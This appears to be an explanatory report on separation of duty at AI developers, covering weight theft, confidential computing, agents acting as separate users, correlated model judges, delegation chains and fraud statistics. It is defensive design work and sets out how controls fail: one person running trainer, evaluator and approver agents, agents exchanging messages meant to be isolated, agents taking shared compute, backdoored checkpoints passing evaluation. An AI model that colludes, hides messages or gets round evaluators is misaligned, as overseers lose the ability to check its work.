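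xAI says that he renamed and compressed the files, deleted his browser history and system logs, and later admitted all this in meetings with his lawyer present. In *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) made him surrender his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. The order was provisional, not a verdict. The same judge has twice dismissed a separate suit by xAI against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

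An exclusion rule could have reduced the loss in this case. Few engineers need access to all of a company's technology, so a static rule could have kept some of it from anyone who trained models. It couldn't have protected the training code he was paid to work on. It isn't clear that he took any weights. xAI calls the stolen material "cutting-edge AI technologies", and Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) refers to an accusation that he took the "entire code base".

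xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, during a routine review of logs from software that detects data leaving the company. If its account is right, the person who copied the files had erased the logs he could reach, and xAI caught him through logs he hadn't erased. This is decent support for keeping logs out of reach of the people whose actions they record, although he had already taken the files.

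### When another company runs the storage

When a developer rents computers from a cloud provider, the provider's staff also act as Storage Administrators, because they can replace disks, copy them, and often capture the contents of a running machine. They aren't users in the developer's access system, so none of its exclusion rules apply to them. Even if Ana is the Storage Administrator and Ben is the Key Custodian, one team at the provider may run both the disks and the key service. Whether one employee there could do both jobs depends on the provider's own separation of duty, which a customer usually can't inspect for itself.

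Nevo and colleagues get stricter about this as the levels rise. At level 2, a standard provider's data centre satisfies their rule about guards. Level 3 requires a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, on machines that no other organisation shares. At level 4, they suspect no standard cloud service would be enough, and they require at least a separate room for the developer's hardware.

*Customer-held keys* restore the split for stored files. The developer keeps the keys in its own system, and the provider's machines must request each use of a key. A provider's administrator who copies a disk gets only encrypted data. But a model can't run while its weights are encrypted. Once the developer releases a key, the decrypted weights are in memory on a machine the provider controls, and an administrator who can capture that memory can take them.

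*Confidential computing* tries to protect the weights during that period. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The processor loads a program into the protected area and calculates its hash.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
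3. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved programs.
4. If both are in order, the service sends the decryption key to the protected area.
5. The program decrypts the weights there, runs the model and returns only its answers.

Nevo and colleagues want a stricter design, in which the protected area generates the key itself, never releases it, runs only audited, signed code, and withstands physical attack. In 2024 they reported overwhelming agreement among experts that confidential computing was important, but they called the version for GPUs, the chips that run most large models, "nascent" and possibly not ready for production. GPU versions at that time had no protection against physical attacks, which is a serious gap if the threat is a technician with a key to the server room. Hardware changes quickly, so a developer choosing a provider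 now should ask for test results on physical attacks instead of relying on a judgement from 2024.

Even if the hardware works perfectly, someone has to decide which programs go on the approved list. If Ana can add one alone, she can add a program that prints out the weights, and the key service will send it the key. Whoever controls the list is in effect a Key Custodian, so the developer should not let that person run weight storage and should require a second person to approve every addition.

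## Who counts as a separate person when AI agents do the work?

Every rule so far counts users, and ANSI limits users to human beings. That did little harm in 2004, but at AI developers, *AI agents* already do much of the work that exclusion rules divide. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, running code and calling other software.

If Ana may launch agents under new accounts and choose a role for each, she can train, test and approve the checkpoint by herself. ANSI's command for adding a user checks only that no existing user has the same name, so the system counts each agent as a separate user. Ana can make one agent a Trainer, another an Evaluator and a third a Release Approver. The static rule is satisfied because no account holds two of the roles. The requirement for three people also seems to be met, because no two accounts have all three permissions between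 them.

If a dishonest employee needs a partner, the person he asks may refuse or report him. Ana doesn't have to persuade her evaluator agent, because she writes its instructions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes a claim from an industry analysis that humans can't approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other". The paper also reports that Microsoft advises cloud customers to use several agents where compliance rules apply, such as one to prepare financial transactions and another to validate them. Whether this separates duties depends on who controls the two agents.

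### How much work do agents do?

Anthropic published figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude, Anthropic's model, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. About 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. If each had its own account, a requirement for three users would be almost no safeguard, because three agents could satisfy it.

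Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also found human researchers still in control after an 11-week investigation. METR did see some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, which may be far too high. But even a much smaller gain for Ana would give Ben more checkpoints than he could evaluate without agents of his own.

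### Three ways to count

Suppose one agent trains checkpoint D and another evaluates it. The developer can count the agents' accounts, the models they run on, or the humans answerable for them. Let A be the set of accounts that worked on D, m(a) the model behind account a, and h(a) the human answerable for it. The three counts are

$$|A|, \qquad |\{m(a) : a \in A\}|, \qquad |\{h(a) : a \in A\}|$$

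If each account has one model and one answerable human, there can't be more models or humans than accounts. But the developer can't infer anything about the number of humans from the number of models.

| Who runs the two agents | Accounts | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana runs both on model X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana runs one on X and the other on Y | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ana runs the trainer and Ben the evaluator, both on X | 2 | 1 | 2 |
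| Ana runs the trainer on X and Ben the evaluator on Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Counting each account as a separate person doesn't restrict Ana at all, but it is still useful because it requires two accounts. Someone who steals one agent's login details, or hides malicious instructions in a web page the agent reads, gets permission to write checkpoints or to evaluate them, but not both.

If each model counts as one person, the rule requires two different models, so a weakness found only in X can't both cause a flaw in D and hide it from the evaluator. The developer has to count models by their weights rather than their product names, so Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would be one model, as would two copies of X with different instructions. The rule would still allow Ana to run both agents.

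Only counting humans preserves the original requirement that two people take part. It needs some care, because Ben may launch an agent whose instructions Ana wrote. The developer could record a set H(a) of everyone who started agent a, wrote its instructions or can change them, and then require the two sets to have nobody in common:

$$H(\text{trainer agent}) \cap H(\text{evaluator agent}) = \emptyset$$

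If Chen maintains a standard prompt that every agent uses, he belongs to both sets, so the rule blocks every evaluation. The developer could exempt him if someone else has to approve his changes to the prompt.

A person can also be answerable for an agent without checking its work. Raj reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to humans. These people are looking for misbehaviour, not signing evaluations, but the numbers suggest how little of the agents' work anyone can read. If Ben is answerable for an agent that he started and never looked at, the count of humans is still correct but the check is worthless. He should choose the tests and sign the evaluation himself. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, similarly reserves certain approvals for humans.

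### Do two models make the same mistakes?

Counting models is useful only if different models make different mistakes. Suppose the trainer agent and the evaluator agent each overlook a certain kind of flaw with probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ. The probability that both overlook it is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With p = 10%, the probability that both fail is 1% if the failures are independent, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if they always fail together, in which case the evaluator adds no protection.

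*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Errors were correlated, and substantially more so between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, so choosing an evaluator from another developer helps avoid shared errors. But the correlation was also higher between more accurate models, which a developer would want as evaluators.

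*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from different developers, on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.742 to 0.822, with a mean of 0.771. If n forecasters have equally large errors and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent forecasters:

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

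For the three models this comes to about 1.2. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters.

This probably overstates how much the models share blind spots, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, and because the human figures come from an earlier study. But there is similar evidence from grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high effort. A decision model from another vendor, built on a different base, also had correlated errors on six of seven sets of graded work. The results don't show whether the cause is shared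 training, literal reading of the instructions or unclear grading conventions.

An AI developer has a further problem when the evaluator agent runs on a model closely related to the checkpoint it evaluates, such as the company's previous release. Experiments on *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own output, bear on this problem. Early ones were hard to interpret because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out.

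*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoided this problem by comparing the rank each medical answer got from the model that wrote it with the ranks it got from outside judges. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so Ben can't fix the bias that way.

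Judges also ranked answers from their own model family higher, by about the same amount, but that calculation included each model's rankings of its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has a better design for measuring family preference because no judge scores its own output.

Other results are weaker or more mixed:

- In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 had a self-preference ratio of 1.47, where 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 1.16 for its family. The uncertainty intervals ran from 0.48 to 2.53 and from 0.63 to 1.75, so neither result rules out zero bias. On coding tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for answers that judges recognised as their own.
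- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every model it tested that handles both images and text. Among models based on Qwen, nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a relative also showed a preference.
- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often a large judge picked its smaller relative with how often the other judges did. Gemma's relative gained 3.80% and LLaMA's 2.63%, but Qwen's lost 2.78%.
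- *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, used three frontier models as judges and also tested those models. It found no strong pattern of judges being lenient towards their own family.

*CAREBench* is the closest of these to a safety evaluation, so its result deserves some weight. The experiments support using an evaluator from a different family where possible, but they don't justify treating two models as independent checkers. None of them had an agent look for a backdoor or another rare danger in a new checkpoint, so we don't know how correlated models' errors are on the task that matters most to the invented developer.

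### Do session rules suit agents better than people?

A session rule doesn't stop a person such as Ana from doing one job in one session and the other in the next. In some ways the rule suits agents better. An agent's run is much like a session, with one account and one task, and the launching software can switch on a single role and refuse any change until the run ends. Ferraiolo and his co-authors objected that people limited to one role at a time would have to keep logging on and off, but software can start a new run for each role without inconveniencing anyone.

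A new run also doesn't have to carry anything over from the last one. If Ana trains D on Monday and evaluates it on Tuesday, she remembers which answers she hoped to get. An evaluator agent that starts on Tuesday has only its instructions and whatever files it can read.

Shared memory can undo this separation. Suppose Ana's trainer agent saves a note that D fails in French and that further French tests would waste time. Her evaluator agent reads the note and skips those tests. No session had both roles active, but the trainer agent still influenced the evaluation. Messages and shared folders can connect runs in the same way. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages.

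The developer could treat connected runs as one session. Let L(s) be the runs connected to run s, including s itself, whether directly or through other runs. The dynamic rule becomes

$$\Big|\Big(\bigcup_{s' \in L(s)} \text{active}(s')\Big) \cap rs\Big| < n$$

Taken literally, with Trainer and Evaluator in rs and n = 2, this forbids every evaluation, because the evaluator agent has to open a file that the trainer agent wrote. The developer needs to exempt a narrow channel between the two agents. In *L3M*'s software example, one agent builds a program but can't run it. Another receives the program by its hash, can't change it, and can write only to a new output folder.

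The evaluator agent could receive checkpoint D by its hash, along with the provenance record, and nothing else from the trainer agent. Ana can send Ben her advice on how to get the best performance from D, and Ben decides what to pass on. Someone could still train D to produce text that misleads the evaluator agent, so Ben should read some of D's answers himself.

Software outside the agents has to enforce the restriction. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks every upload, email, memory write and new sub-agent before allowing it. For example, an agent can request to save a note for another agent, but the monitor can block it.

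### Tracing an agent back to a person

Counting humans requires a reliable record of who is behind each agent, including agents that other agents started. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets goals for such a record: authority should start with a logged-in human, and each agent should be able to pass on only some of the authority it received. Anyone investigating a privileged action can then follow the chain back to the human. *DelegateGuard* also requires authority to narrow with each delegation, and applies this rule to the purpose of the work, the operations an agent may perform, the places it may send data and how much further it may delegate.

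If every agent's permissions are a subset of those of whoever started it, then all the agents descended from user u, written D(u), have no more permissions between them than u has:

$$\bigcup_{a \,\in\, D(u)} \text{permissions}(a) \;\subseteq\; \text{permissions}(u)$$

This is very useful for static rules because the exclusion rules for Ana, Ben and Chen also apply to their agents, so nobody has to write separate rules for 30,000 accounts. If Ana is a Trainer but not an Evaluator or Release Approver, she can't use her agents to complete a release, even if she starts a thousand of them.

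Narrowing each agent's permissions to part of Ana's authority isn't enough if she holds two roles under a per-checkpoint rule. She can still give one agent permission to write D and another permission to approve it. The system can refuse the approval only if the history records h(a), the human at the start of the chain, instead of the agent's account.

*L3M* allows an agent to grant permissions to the agents it starts but never to itself. That rule alone would let an agent give a forbidden job to a sub-agent, so a developer should combine it with narrowing.

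An agent shared by Ana and Ben could end up with Ana's permission to write and Ben's permission to evaluate, so the system should handle each request using only the authority of the person who made it. An agent that runs every night and belongs to no one needs a named person responsible for it, like any shared account.

Removing a person's access must also remove it from every agent in the chain. ANSI lets vendors decide whether deleting a user ends that user's open sessions or lets them finish, so Ana's agents could keep running after she leaves her job. *DelegateGuard* includes *cascading revocation*, which withdraws authority from every agent further down the chain. *Delegation Without Trust* warns that its protection against stolen credentials is only as strong as the proof of which program is using them. If Ana can make her agent appear to be Ben's, the system will count two people when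 only Ana has acted.

These measures limit what agents can do, but agents may still be able to do more than their job requires. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents that share computers and have broader technical permissions than their written assignments. According to the paper, human organisations close that gap "with process, not access control". A human evaluator with write access to the checkpoint folder usually knows that changing files there is someone else's job. A developer shouldn't count on an agent to follow the same convention, and should remove the agent's write permission.

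Agents can interfere with each other even when their permissions are exact. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent raises the priority of its own incident, as its assignment allows, and so pushes another agent out of a shared slot. A trainer agent could similarly mark its job as urgent and take the computers that the evaluator agent needs. No exclusion rule covers this, because the trainer agent never uses the Evaluator role. The developer could reserve some computing time for evaluation.

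To find combinations that the rules miss, a developer could use the method in *AuthorityLens* (2026). It works backwards from Li and colleagues' kind of requirement to find the smallest groups of *principals* (the parties whose authority it measures) that could together carry out a sensitive action. If the developer enters agent accounts as the principals, Ana's trainer, evaluator and approver agents appear as a group of three. If the developer replaces each account with the human answerable for it, the group contains only Ana.

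## How well does separation of duty work, and what does it cost?

The case for separating duties at AI developers rests mostly on proofs about what the rules allow, expert opinion such as RAND's, and single incidents such as Linwei Ding's thefts from Google. None of these shows how many losses a rule prevents. The ideal study would compare thefts, mistakes and bad releases at similar developers with and without separation of duty. Fraud examiners have better numbers, but those numbers cover money and goods stolen from all sorts of employers.

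### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) publishes a large study of fraud by insiders every two years. *Occupational Fraud 2026* is based on an online survey in which each examiner described the largest insider fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them.

Examiners in the survey named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of fraud cases, someone overriding the controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. Letting one person order goods and pay for them would presumably count as a lack of internal controls, but so would many other failings, and ACFE doesn't break the 33% down.

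The survey also compared losses by the number of people involved.

| People who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls together, but large frauds may also need more people. Either way, the table doesn't show that forcing a thief to find a partner reduces losses. Separation would help mainly by deterring lone employees from attempting fraud, and a survey of completed investigations can't include frauds that no one attempted.

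The table probably also exaggerates how common groups are. Of the examiners surveyed, 59% had investigated more than five frauds in the previous two years, but each reported only the largest. An examiner who had seen one employee steal $55,000 and a group steal $324,000 would have told ACFE only about the group.

ACFE also compared organisations with and without each of 18 controls, but separation of duty wasn't one of them. The nearest was job rotation or mandatory vacation, which makes a colleague take over someone's work for a while. The median loss was $65,000 at organisations with this control and $128,000 at those without it, and the median fraud lasted 8 months instead of 12.

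All 18 controls on the list, including job rotation, were associated with lower losses. Organisations with a code of conduct had a median loss of $100,000, against $200,000 for those without, a slightly bigger proportional difference than for job rotation. A written code is unlikely to halve what people steal. More likely, the 12% of organisations without one were badly run in other ways, and the same could be true of those that never rotate jobs.

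Even if job rotation halves fraud losses, it might do little to prevent the theft of model weights. An employee who pads invoices every month has to keep hiding it, so a replacement might notice. Someone with read access to the weights might need only a day to copy them. ACFE's cases also all involve deliberate fraud, while a separate evaluator is there largely to catch honest mistakes. Only 15 of the cases came from research and development departments.

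### Does a second reader catch mistakes?

Code review is a closer comparison for honest mistakes. A second engineer reads a change to a program before it takes effect. A company can count the faults the reviewer finds, but the faults that both engineers miss are harder to count.

One standard estimate uses two reviewers who work separately. If the first finds a faults, the second finds b, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

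$$N \approx \frac{a\,b}{m}$$

Suppose Ben finds 20 faults in a program and Chen finds 15, including 10 that Ben also found. The estimated total is 30. Chen's review raised the number found from 20 to 25, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that one reviewer finding a fault doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. If they have similar habits and overlook the same faults, more than five remain.

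A good result for code would be weak evidence about checkpoints, because nobody can read billions of weights from beginning to end as a reviewer can read a 50-line change. The estimate also needs many faults to count, and a checkpoint may have only one hidden backdoor. Results from code review are more useful for the programs around the model, such as the scripts that run tests or check signatures.

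### When two people cheat together

Suppose Ana trains a checkpoint with a backdoor, and Ben's tests miss it. Ana tells Chen what the backdoor does and promises him a share of the profits, so he approves the checkpoint. Three different people did the three jobs, so every exclusion rule is satisfied.

ACFE's figures don't show how often this happens, although 49% of its cases involved two or more people. Only 48% of the accomplices were other employees, while 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. A vendor who pays bribes is part of the fraud but doesn't hold the second role in the company's system, so one employee may still have had all the access the fraud required.

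A developer can make collusion less likely by choosing people who have less reason to cooperate. *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (Wang and Li, 2007) notes that close relatives are much more likely to collude than other pairs of users, and its model allows rules about relationships between users as well as their roles. In its example, a university submits a grant proposal to an outside sponsor. Four different people must carry out the first four steps, and the two reviewers must have no conflict of interest with the person who prepared the proposal.

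The invented developer could likewise bar Ana's relatives, her manager and anyone she manages from approving her checkpoints. But the system can only check recorded relationships, so it can exclude her husband if the company knows they are married but will probably miss an old friend.

### Choosing the approver at random

Clark and Wilson also suggested, as Simon and Zurko recount, that a company could randomly pick the people who perform an operation. Conspirators could then work together only if they happened to be chosen.

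As with randomly chosen evaluators, Ana would get her one accomplice among ten equally likely approvers one time in ten. This assumes that:

- the draw is fair, and Ana can't predict or influence it;
- she has exactly one accomplice among the ten;
- each of the other nine would notice the problem and refuse.

The protection weakens quickly if she can try again. With an independent draw each time, her chance of getting the accomplice at least once in n attempts is

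$$1 - \left(\tfrac{9}{10}\right)^n$$

| Attempts | Chance of drawing the accomplice at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |

How many attempts she gets depends on what the honest approvers do. If they only send the checkpoint back with comments, she can keep going. Suppose instead that an honest approver reports her with probability d, which ends her attempts. On each draw she succeeds with probability 1/10, gets reported with probability 9d/10, and otherwise tries again. Her chance of succeeding before anyone reports her is then

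$$\frac{1/10}{1/10 + 9d/10} = \frac{1}{1 + 9d}$$

This is 10% if they always report her, 18% if they report her half the time, and 53% if they report her one time in ten. Random selection therefore works well only if a suspicious request has consequences.

Ana may also get a new draw without a refusal. She could withdraw the request when she sees that her accomplice was not chosen, or train the checkpoint for a few more minutes so that it has a new hash. To prevent this, the developer should keep the same approver for that checkpoint and anything she derives from it. She could also wait for a night when only three approvers are on duty. If her accomplice is one of them, her chance of drawing the accomplice rises to one in three.

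Drawing two different approvers helps a lot. One accomplice is then never enough, and even with two accomplices among the ten, the chance of drawing both is

$$\frac{2}{10} \times \frac{1}{9} = \frac{1}{45}$$

or about 2%. None of this helps the three-person company. Once Ana has trained a checkpoint and Ben has evaluated it, Chen is the only person left to draw.

### Signing without reading

Chen can let a bad checkpoint through without being dishonest. He may trust Ben, have 15 other requests waiting, or assume that somebody would have told him about a serious problem. The system records the same approval whether he spent a day or ten seconds on the evidence.

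If a reviewer properly examines a fraction r of requests and notices a given fault in a fraction q of those, the reviewer catches it with probability rq. For example, a reviewer who notices 80% of faults in the requests they examine, but examines only one request in four, catches 20% of all faults.

A careless second check can be worse than none, because the first person may rely on it. Suppose Ana would catch 80% of her own mistakes if she knew nobody else would look, but only 60% if she expected Chen to check.

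| Arrangement | Ana misses | Chen misses | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 20% | – | 20% |
| Ana, then a careful Chen | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Ana, then a careless Chen | 40% | 80% | 32% |

With these invented numbers, the second check is worth having only if Chen catches at least half of the problems that reach him. Real numbers will differ, but a developer can measure some of them. For example, it could occasionally submit a request with a deliberate fault, such as test results for a different hash, and see whether the approver notices. Separate software would have to block the release in case the approver missed the fault.

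A few trials give the developer only a rough estimate of how often approvers catch faults. If approvers catch 14 faults out of 20, the observed rate is 70%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%. Approvers may also review more carefully once they know about the trials, which would improve the reviews but distort the measurement.

### The price in people and delay

People often check carelessly because careful checking takes time. Suppose Ben needs three working days to evaluate a checkpoint and the developer produces two every five-day week. Every three weeks he receives six checkpoints and finishes five, so his backlog keeps growing until the developer hires another evaluator, trains fewer release candidates, or lets Ben do less on each one. Letting Ben do less costs nothing at first and requires no rule change.

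Small organisations seem to find it harder to put controls in place. In ACFE's sample, 79% of organisations with at least 100 employees had management review, compared with 41% of smaller ones. For job rotation or mandatory vacation, the figures were 32% and 8%. ACFE attributes the gap to small businesses often lacking the time and money. This is plausible, but the survey covers only organisations that had suffered a fraud.

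### Can anyone finish the release?

Sometimes the rules make a task impossible rather than just slow. The *workflow satisfiability problem* is to determine whether a company can assign every step of a task to somebody with permission to do it, without breaking any rule about who may do which steps together. Wang and Li call such an assignment a valid plan.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen have the following permissions.

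| Step | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Train | Ana or Chen |
| Evaluate | Ben |
| Approve | Ana or Chen |
| Deploy | Ben |

For each checkpoint, three different people must train, evaluate and approve it, and the approver may not deploy it. Two plans are valid. In one, Ana trains and Chen approves, and in the other they swap roles. Ben evaluates and deploys in both.

Now the developer adds one more exclusion, that whoever evaluates a checkpoint may not deploy it, because a second person might notice if the deployed file differed from the evaluated one. Ben is the only Evaluator and the only Deployer, so neither plan is valid any longer and the developer can't release anything.

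*A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) explains that an administrator who meets such a deadlock can grant someone an extra permission, which departs from the intended policy, or cancel the task, which stops the business. Here an extra permission would do little harm. If Ana becomes a Deployer, she can train and deploy, while Ben evaluates and Chen approves. If the developer also forbids trainers to deploy their own checkpoints, each of the four steps needs a different person, so no new permission will help and the developer has to hire someone.

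The invented developer could also waive one of the rules. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) considers assigning a penalty to each broken constraint and looking for the plan with the lowest penalty when no valid one exists. The developer would probably rather let Ben deploy a checkpoint he had evaluated than let Ana approve one she had trained. It should decide in advance which rule to waive, because people facing a deadline are likely to waive whichever one is in their way.

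A release can also get stuck halfway even though a valid plan existed at the start. *A Reference Monitor for Workflow Systems with Constrained Task Execution* (Crampton, 2005) gives the example of two tasks that need different people, where only one user may perform the second. The system has to refuse that user's request to do the first task, even if she has permission for it. Similarly, if Chen is the only Release Approver, nobody can approve a checkpoint that he trains.

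Crampton's system can therefore check, before each step, whether the person has permission, whether the step would break a rule, and whether the remaining steps could still be completed afterwards. An AI developer should apply the third check only to checkpoints meant for release. Many training runs are experiments, and there is no reason to stop Chen from running one just because nobody could approve the result.

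Finding a valid plan is easy for a small company, because three people and four steps give only 3⁴ = 81 assignments to check. But Bergé and colleagues mention a loan process with 13 steps, which ten people could divide in 10 trillion ways. Wang and Li prove that finding a valid plan, like deciding whether static rules enforce a requirement, is hard in the worst case. It stays manageable when there are few steps and the rules only require that two steps be done by the same person or by different people. Rules about other relationships, such as family ties, make it harder.

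### What happens when somebody is away?

A plan that works with everyone present may fail during a holiday. *Resiliency* means that the company can still finish the task when up to t people are absent. Wang and Li define three levels:

- In *static* resiliency, the absences happen before the work starts.
- In *decremental* resiliency, people may also drop out during the work, but they don't return to it, and no more than t are missing by the end.
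- In *dynamic* resiliency, people may leave and return, with no more than t missing at any one time.

Dynamic resiliency is the hardest to achieve, and even ordinary holidays and illnesses make it necessary. Suppose a release needs only training and approval, which different people must do. Ana may do either, Ben may only train and Chen may only approve. If any one of them is away for the whole release, the other two can complete it.

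But suppose Ben is on holiday when training has to start, so Ana trains the checkpoint. Ben comes back, and then Chen falls ill. Only one person was missing at each point, yet nobody can approve the checkpoint, because Ana trained it and Ben isn't an approver. The developer can wait for Chen, give Ben a new role in a hurry, or break the rule.

### Static and per-checkpoint rules compared

Covering absences can take more staff under a static rule than under a per-checkpoint rule. Suppose a release takes k steps by k different people, and the developer wants to cope with up to t absences at any one time. Under a static rule, each person can hold only one of the k roles, and each role needs t + 1 holders, so the developer needs k(t + 1) people. Under a per-checkpoint rule, k + t people are enough if everyone can do every job. Before the last step, k − 1 people have already acted, so t + 1 remain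 and at least one of them is present.

| Different people per release | Absences to cope with | Staff under a static rule | Staff under a per-checkpoint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 |

The last column is a minimum. A good trainer may be a poor evaluator, and a company where only some people can do each job will need a number in between. Even so, the saving is large for a small developer, which gives some support to Simon and Zurko's complaint that static rules are too rigid.

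Static rules are easier to audit than per-checkpoint rules. An auditor can check the current list of roles against a static rule in an afternoon, but also has to look for people who changed jobs and for roles that share permissions. Under a per-checkpoint rule, the auditor has to examine who did what to every release and to the earlier checkpoints it was built from. Software can compare the names in those records, but the auditor still has to verify them.

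A static rule doesn't depend on records of who trained each checkpoint, so it keeps Ana from approving anything even if those records are a mess. Under a per-checkpoint rule, a trainer could approve her own work wherever the record is missing. If 10 out of 500 checkpoints have no named author because they came from a shared account, the rule covers 98% of them. That may be good enough against honest mistakes, which could happen on any checkpoint. It is much worse against a dishonest trainer who knows about the shared account, because she can choose to use it.
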